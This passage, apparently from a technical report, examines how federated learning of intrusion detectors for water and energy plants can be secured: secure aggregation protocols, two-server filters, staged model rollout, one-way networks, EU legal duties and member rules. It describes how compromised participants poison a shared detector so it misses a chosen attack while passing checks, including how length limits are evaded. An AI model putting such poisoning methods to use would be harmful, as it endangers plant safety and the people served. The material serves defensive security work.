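| Exchanges per training round | 6 | 7 | 9 to 13 with 500 to 2,000 nodes | 3 |
| Data sent by each node | Over 2 MB for 10,000 parameters | 47 kB for 10,000 | 365 kB for 10,000 | 660 kB for about 16,000 |
| Result if a node breaks the protocol | Round may fail | Round fails | Coordinator removes the node | Coordinator removes the node |

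Having fewer exchanges helps when connections are unreliable, because a node may drop out during any of them. But Armadillo wouldn't work for ten plants. It distributes pieces of the decryption keys among a committee of 512 participants, and with its published key length it would need more than 255 members even if none failed or cheated. It suits a utility with thousands of meters, provided that the meters or their gateways can produce the proofs. Producing them took about 15 seconds on the Apple processor for 16,000 parameters.

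All these systems reveal to the coordinator the sum of the updates and that each update is within the limit. RoFL may also reveal each update's approximate length, because Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting the limit at 1.5 times the median length that nodes report. ACORN-robust and Armadillo guarantee privacy only against a coordinator that follows the protocol. RoFL and ACORN-detect are said to protect privacy even if the coordinator deviates from it, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither has a formal proof of this that covers the limit checks.

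A limit on the length of each update stops one node from replacing the whole model in a single round, but the node can still change the model gradually. Lycklama and colleagues let one node out of 30 attack in every round. The node succeeded less than 10% of the time in making the model misread ordinary 7s as 1s. Its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds when it targeted only 7s written in the European style, which are rare in the data, because few honest updates corrected the mistake. A planned attack that no honest plant has recorded is a similarly rare target.

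The limit also fails when the attacker controls enough nodes. With about 27% of them under the attacker's control, even the attack on ordinary 7s succeeded more than half the time. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could keep control of such a large share of randomly chosen phones, but three compromised water plants would make up 30% of the participants in every round.

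A free rider passes as well, since an update of zero satisfies any limit.

### Two servers, or several groups

With two coordinators, each plant can split its update into two random shares that add up to the update, and send one to each coordinator. For example, plant A splits 2 into 9 and −7, B splits 5 into −4 and 9, and C splits 3 into 6 and −3. The first coordinator's shares add up to 11 and the second's to −1, so the combined total is 10, the sum of the three updates. Neither coordinator can work out an individual update unless they collude, in which case they can work out all of them.

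Besides adding updates, the servers can jointly check an update's length or run a more elaborate filter by exchanging further masked values. Lycklama and colleagues note that this is more efficient than proofs to a single server. The filter is no more or less effective than it would be on visible updates, but it is slower, and any results it releases may reveal something about individual plants.

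The servers might also report a false total. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) adds tags to the shares so that participants can detect a false total. The tags don't show whether the plants' own updates were fraudulent.

Ma and colleagues doubt that the two-server arrangement is practical, because one organisation can rarely isolate two of its own servers convincingly, and outside servers add work and risk. Ten utilities are in a better position than a phone company, because their regulator could run one server and a university the other, as long as the same contractor doesn't maintain both.

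Another compromise is to apply secure aggregation within groups and let the coordinator compare the group sums. The coordinator can then reject a suspicious group, but this also discards the honest members' updates, and the coordinator still can't identify which member cheated.

Small federations have too few groups for this. Suppose the coordinator randomly divides ten plants into five pairs and takes the median of the five sums. If three plants are attackers, they land in three different pairs two times out of three, and then most of the sums are false. Without the groups, only three of the ten updates would be false. Changing the groups every round doesn't solve the problem and may expose individual plants' updates. If the updates in the example stayed the same for three rounds, the coordinator could learn that A + B = 7, B + C = 8 and A + C = 5, and work out that A = 2.

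Nodes can also be grouped solely for privacy. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion* (2026) describes protocols in which nodes send masked updates through relays, and only the central server obtains the total. A grid operator could use this to keep district servers from reading individual updates, but then no server could filter out fraudulent ones.

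For ten utilities, two independent servers with a joint filter would best preserve the ability to inspect updates. If the utilities can't agree on who should run the servers, ACORN-style limits combined with telemetry checks are more practical. The table compares the main defences.

| Defence | Against false nodes | Against fraudulent updates | Against reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and signatures | Help: keep out impostors and Sybil nodes | Help a little: limit the number of attackers | Help only against outsiders |
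| Attestation | Helps | Helps a little: misses false data | No effect, unless it covers the coordinator |
| Robust aggregation | Usually fails if false nodes form a majority | Helps, but careful attackers get through | Hinders: usually needs visible updates |
| Process-invariant checks | Help if a false node lacks plausible telemetry | Help against false data, not altered updates | Hinder slightly: reveal constants of the process |
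| Audits that repeat the training | No effect | Help against altered updates | Hinder: the auditor sees the data |
| Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption | Hinders similarity checks for Sybil nodes | Hinders most filters | Helps, but less in small federations |
| Secure aggregation with length limits | No effect: each false node gets its own allowance | Helps against enlarged updates only | Helps as secure aggregation does |
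| Two servers with a joint filter | As good as the filter | As good as the filter | Helps unless the servers collude |
| Aggregation within groups | Helps only if most groups are honest | Helps a little in large federations | Helps less than one large sum |
| Differential privacy | No effect | Mixed: clipping helps, noise hinders filters | Helps, often at a high cost in accuracy |
| Larger batches and more local steps | No effect | No effect | Help against a curious coordinator, less against a malicious one |
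| HyperFL++ | No effect | Hinders tests of individual models | Helps against the one attack tested |

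## How can plant design and rules limit the harm?

Suppose three compromised plants have trained the ten utilities' shared detector to ignore one attack, in which an intruder pumps a tank empty while a false reading shows a constant level. The poisoned model has passed every check at the coordinator, and all ten plants are about to receive it. The harm depends on what each plant allows the model to do and on what else could detect that the tank is draining.

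### Advice, control and independent safety systems

The detector only gives advice. It can raise an alarm, but it can't open a valve or start a pump. This protects the plant from a bad recommendation, because an operator can reject it. It doesn't help when the detector misses a problem, because the operator then has no alarm to review.

CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information that the model misses, and may forget how to run equipment by hand. Its December 2025 guidance, written with Australia's cyber agency and other partners, recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses.

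Models that control equipment need tighter limits, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. CISA advises against giving AI active control without a person in the loop. The plant's controller can also limit the model's commands. Suppose a model sets the chlorine dose, currently 1.0 milligrams per litre, and the controller keeps the dose between 0.8 and 1.2 and changes it by at most 0.05 per hour. If a corrupted model then sets the dose to 5.0, the actual dose rises only to 1.2, over four hours.

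A safety system works separately from the model and the controller. In the tank attack, water leaves at 3.6 cubic metres per hour from a tank with a cross-section of 2 square metres, so the level falls by 1.8 metres per hour. If the water starts at 3 metres and a float switch at 0.5 metres cuts power to the pump, the pump stops after about 83 minutes. The false level reading does not affect the switch, which has its own float and its own wire to the motor.

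If the switch sent its signal through the same controller as the pump, an intruder who rewrote the control program could disable both. For this reason, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends separating control systems from safety systems. Separated safety systems can still be attacked, and malware for safety controllers, such as Trisis, already exists. Safety systems also respond only to the hazards their designers chose. The float switch keeps the pump from running dry, but it would not detect a small loss of water every night.

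### The poisoned detector's route into the plant

CISA's December guidance advises operators to test an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the working plant. A careful water utility might take the poisoned detector through six stages:

1. **Delivery.** The plant checks the model's signature and hash. Both are valid, because the coordinator really did produce this model.
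2. **Ordinary tests.** Engineers run the detector on old recordings. A badly damaged model would fail here. This one passes, because its overall F1 score has hardly changed, as in the SWaT experiment by Nijsse and colleagues.
3. **Attack tests.** Engineers edit normal recordings to imitate attacks, for example by freezing a level reading while a pump runs. The old detector raises an alarm on this example and the new one doesn't. The plant catches the poisoned model if its collection contains a similar attack.
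4. **Parallel running.** The old and new detectors both read live telemetry for a few weeks, and operators act only on the old one's alarms. This exposes a model that raises too many alarms, but it reveals the blind spot only if the attack happens during those weeks.
5. **Staged release.** One plant installs the model, then three more, then the rest. The blind spot stays hidden, but an intruder who wants to attack all ten plants unnoticed has to wait for the last one.
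6. **Operation.** The intruder drains the tank and the detector stays silent. The float switch stops the pump.

Engineers have the best chance of catching the model at the third stage, provided they compare the two detectors attack by attack. If a detector stops catching one of 20 attacks, its average detection rate falls by only five percentage points, which could look like normal variation.

Each plant should build its own collection and keep it private, because an attacker who knew the contents could train the model to pass. Separate collections also cover more attacks. If each of the seven honest plants had an independent 20% chance of including something similar to the tank attack, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them would catch it. The other plants benefit only if a rejection at one plant pauses the release everywhere. A dishonest member could use that rule to block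 good models, so a plant that rejects a model should have to show an independent tester the recording that the model failed on.

A plant could also keep a detector trained only on its own telemetry. Poisoned updates from other plants can't reach it, although a local detector is usually weaker. The main drawback is extra false alarms. A detector that scores the telemetry every five seconds produces 17,280 scores a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.01% means nearly two a day, and a second detector could double that. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes or unnecessary shutdowns.

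### Fallback and rollback

The process invariant for tank levels is a simple rule that can check live telemetry as well as training data. It would have caught the tank attack sooner than the float switch did, by flagging the constant reading within five seconds. An intruder could still evade this check, but would need more access or preparation.

Rules like this one, staff inspection rounds and limits on individual sensors give the plant a fallback when it switches the model off. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, for example when the model's performance drops too far. A blind spot would not trigger a performance threshold, because measured performance stays normal. Operators also need the authority to switch the model off on a warning alone, such as news of a break-in at another member. A plant can test its fallback by working a shift without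 the model.

Plants can return to a clean model only if they have kept a copy from before the poisoning. CISA's April guide recommends a full backup immediately before and after every change to an OT system, and regular tests that the backups still work. But the previous version may also be poisoned. Nijsse and colleagues cite an average stay of 42 days for ransomware groups. If the federation releases a model every month, an intruder who stays that long could influence two releases. The plants therefore need several old versions and a record of who contributed to each.

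Keeping old versions of a model creates a privacy risk. According to the December guidance, a model may retain pressures, flows and other short-lived process data in statistical form for longer than the plant intended. CISA warns that centralised operational data helps attackers, which is an argument for federated learning, but its warning about retention also applies to federated models, and every member holds a copy. A sensible compromise is to keep old models offline and delete them after a fixed period, perhaps a year.

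### Delivering models through a one-way network

Engineers protect OT by letting data out and very little in. The strictest method is a data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in only one direction. In its December guidance, CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data or summaries out to an AI system without giving that system lasting access to the OT network.

A model update is a summary, so sending it out fits this advice well. But the plant can't start the next round until it receives the new shared model. The SWaT experiment ran for 25 rounds, which would mean 25 deliveries into every plant. If the node opens the connection and downloads the model, the firewall needs no open inbound port, but a file from outside still enters the OT network, and a diode would block it.

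The December guidance doesn't mention federated learning, and the April guide covers OT security in general, so neither resolves this conflict. Their advice still suggests two designs.

In the first arrangement, training and detection take place outside the OT network. A data diode carries a copy of the telemetry to a machine in the demilitarized zone between OT and the business systems. That machine trains the model, exchanges updates with the coordinator and runs the finished detector. Nothing has to return to the OT network, because an intrusion detector only reads telemetry.

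The drawbacks are manageable. Alarms appear on a separate screen, although CISA would prefer AI monitoring to be built into the displays operators already use. The machine also stores months of telemetry in a more exposed place. An intruder there could steal this data, falsify updates or silence the detector, but could not reach the pumps through the diode.

The second design suits a model that has to run inside the OT network, such as one that sets the chlorine dose. The plant still trains outside and brings in only the finished model, so 25 deliveries become one. For updates to security software, the April guide recommends a staging server in the demilitarized zone that downloads each update and pushes it into the plant. The same arrangement would work for models:

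- The server downloads the finished model and verifies its signature.
- It checks that the file contains exactly the expected number of ordinary numbers and no program code. This would reduce the danger from flaws like the one in NVIDIA FLARE's message format.
- Engineers run their tests on a copy.
- The server pushes the approved file into the OT network through a connection that is closed the rest of the time.

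A detector with 100,000 four-byte parameters takes up only 400 kilobytes, so a technician could also bring it in on a memory stick. The April guide recommends encrypting such media, auditing their use and verifying signatures.

Bringing in one finished model also makes review practical. The April guide calls for engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews before any change to OT. Staff could review a new model this way every three months, but hardly 25 intermediate versions in one night. The first design is the better choice for the ten water plants because it gives them a working detector without any route back into the plant.

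Whichever design they choose, the plants must be able to leave the federation quickly. The April guide recommends designing OT networks so that each part can keep working without outside connections, and deciding in advance who may disconnect a system and when. It also recommends testing the response plan at least once a year. For a federation, that test should include unplugging the training machine.

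### Who is legally bound

CISA's two documents are voluntary. In the European Union, three laws cover parts of the problem, and each binds someone different.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, applies through national law to "essential and important entities", which include many energy and water suppliers. *Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles, lists the minimum measures these organisations must take, including incident handling, backups and the security of relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. A company that runs the coordinator is clearly a service provider, but a fellow member may not be, since it only contributes updates.

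Under NIS2, an operator has 24 hours to give an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report, as Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* summarises. The operator reports to a national response team or authority and, where appropriate, to its customers. Incidents that could cause severe disruption also count as significant, so a poisoned detector might qualify before it misses an attack. But these reporting rules don't explicitly require plant 7 to tell the other nine plants.

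The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The act covers a company that sells a training gateway, and probably also covers the company's cloud coordinator if the gateway needs it for any of its functions. It probably doesn't cover ten utilities that write a detector for their own use and don't supply it commercially.

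Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the risks of federated learning. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality (European Commission, *Article 15*). It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

Two parts of the wording fit a federation poorly. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a dishonest member is authorised to take part. It also defines model poisoning as tampering with pre-trained components, which doesn't obviously cover a fraudulent update sent during training.

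Article 15 may not apply to the water plants' detector. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component, including in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this category as narrow under the Commission's draft guidelines. A recital in the original AI Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and an intrusion detector appears to fit that description. A model that controls chlorine is more likely to qualify as high-risk, because its failure could endanger people's health.

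The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A new set of parameters is arguably not a new design, so a private federation that starts before December 2027 might retrain its model for years without having to meet Article 15. The regulation also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. That act concerns the security of products, so compliance with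 it would not show whether the members' updates are honest.

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, is binding only where a contract, regulator or law requires it. Plants that follow it group their systems into zones with similar security needs and control the connections between zones, called conduits. A link to a coordinator would be a conduit. The standards help a plant secure that link, but not judge whether the data arriving through it can be trusted.

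NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers federated learning, including poisoning by participants and the reconstruction of training data. It gives the utilities a shared vocabulary and a list of possible defences. The utilities still have to decide how to introduce a model into a plant and what to do with a member that sends false updates.

### Rules among the members

The ten utilities will have to settle those questions by contract. Besides proof of identity, they could require each applicant to replace all factory passwords and pass a test of its plant's ability to disconnect. Each applicant should also name every company with remote access to its training machine or historian, so that members can see how many plants a break-in at one contractor would expose.

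The contract should require a plant to tell the other members within 24 hours if an intruder may have reached its training machine or historian, even if the water supply was never in danger. Companies are reluctant to admit break-ins to competitors, so the contract could offer liability protection to members that report promptly and penalise those that conceal an incident. It should also let an independent auditor repeat a member's training for randomly chosen rounds.

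Expelling a plant should take stronger evidence than suspending it. Filters often flag honest plants that are merely unusual, so a suspicious update should be enough to suspend a plant for a few rounds but not to expel it. Suspension does the plant little harm because its existing detector keeps running. Expulsion should require evidence from an audit or investigation. The coordinator shouldn't decide alone, because a malicious one could remove honest members until the attackers had a majority. A vote by the members is safer, although an attacker who controls three plants may also influence three votes.

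Expelling plant 7 doesn't remove its past influence from the model. The coordinator could try subtracting the plant's old updates, but the honest plants have reacted to them in the meantime. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and its best value for the honest plants is 0.52. In the first round, the honest plants' weighted updates add 0.02 and plant 7's adds 0.06, which gives 0.58. In the second round, the honest plants pull the value back by 0.02 and plant 7 sends zero:

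$$0.50 + 0.02 + 0.06 - 0.02 = 0.56$$

Subtracting plant 7's 0.06 now gives 0.50, although two rounds without plant 7 would have ended at 0.52. The subtraction also undoes the honest plants' work. The error becomes harder to predict over many rounds and with thousands of interacting parameters. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator can't subtract plant 7's updates because it never saw them.

The reliable method is to go back to a model saved before the first suspect round and retrain it without plant 7. Retraining a small detector takes little compute, so the ten utilities could probably do it overnight and would spend most of their effort testing the result. If nobody knows when the intrusion began, they should retrain from scratch.

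Retraining also removes plant 7's honest contributions, such as its experience with ozone equipment. If an intruder broke into the plant, the others could readmit it once it has rebuilt its training machine, and let it train on telemetry recorded before the break-in. If the company itself cheated, it still has a copy of the old detector and can use it to look for attacks that raise no alarm. The remaining plants should then train their new detector from different starting parameters and set new alarm thresholds, so that an attack that gets past the old detector is less likely to get past the new one.
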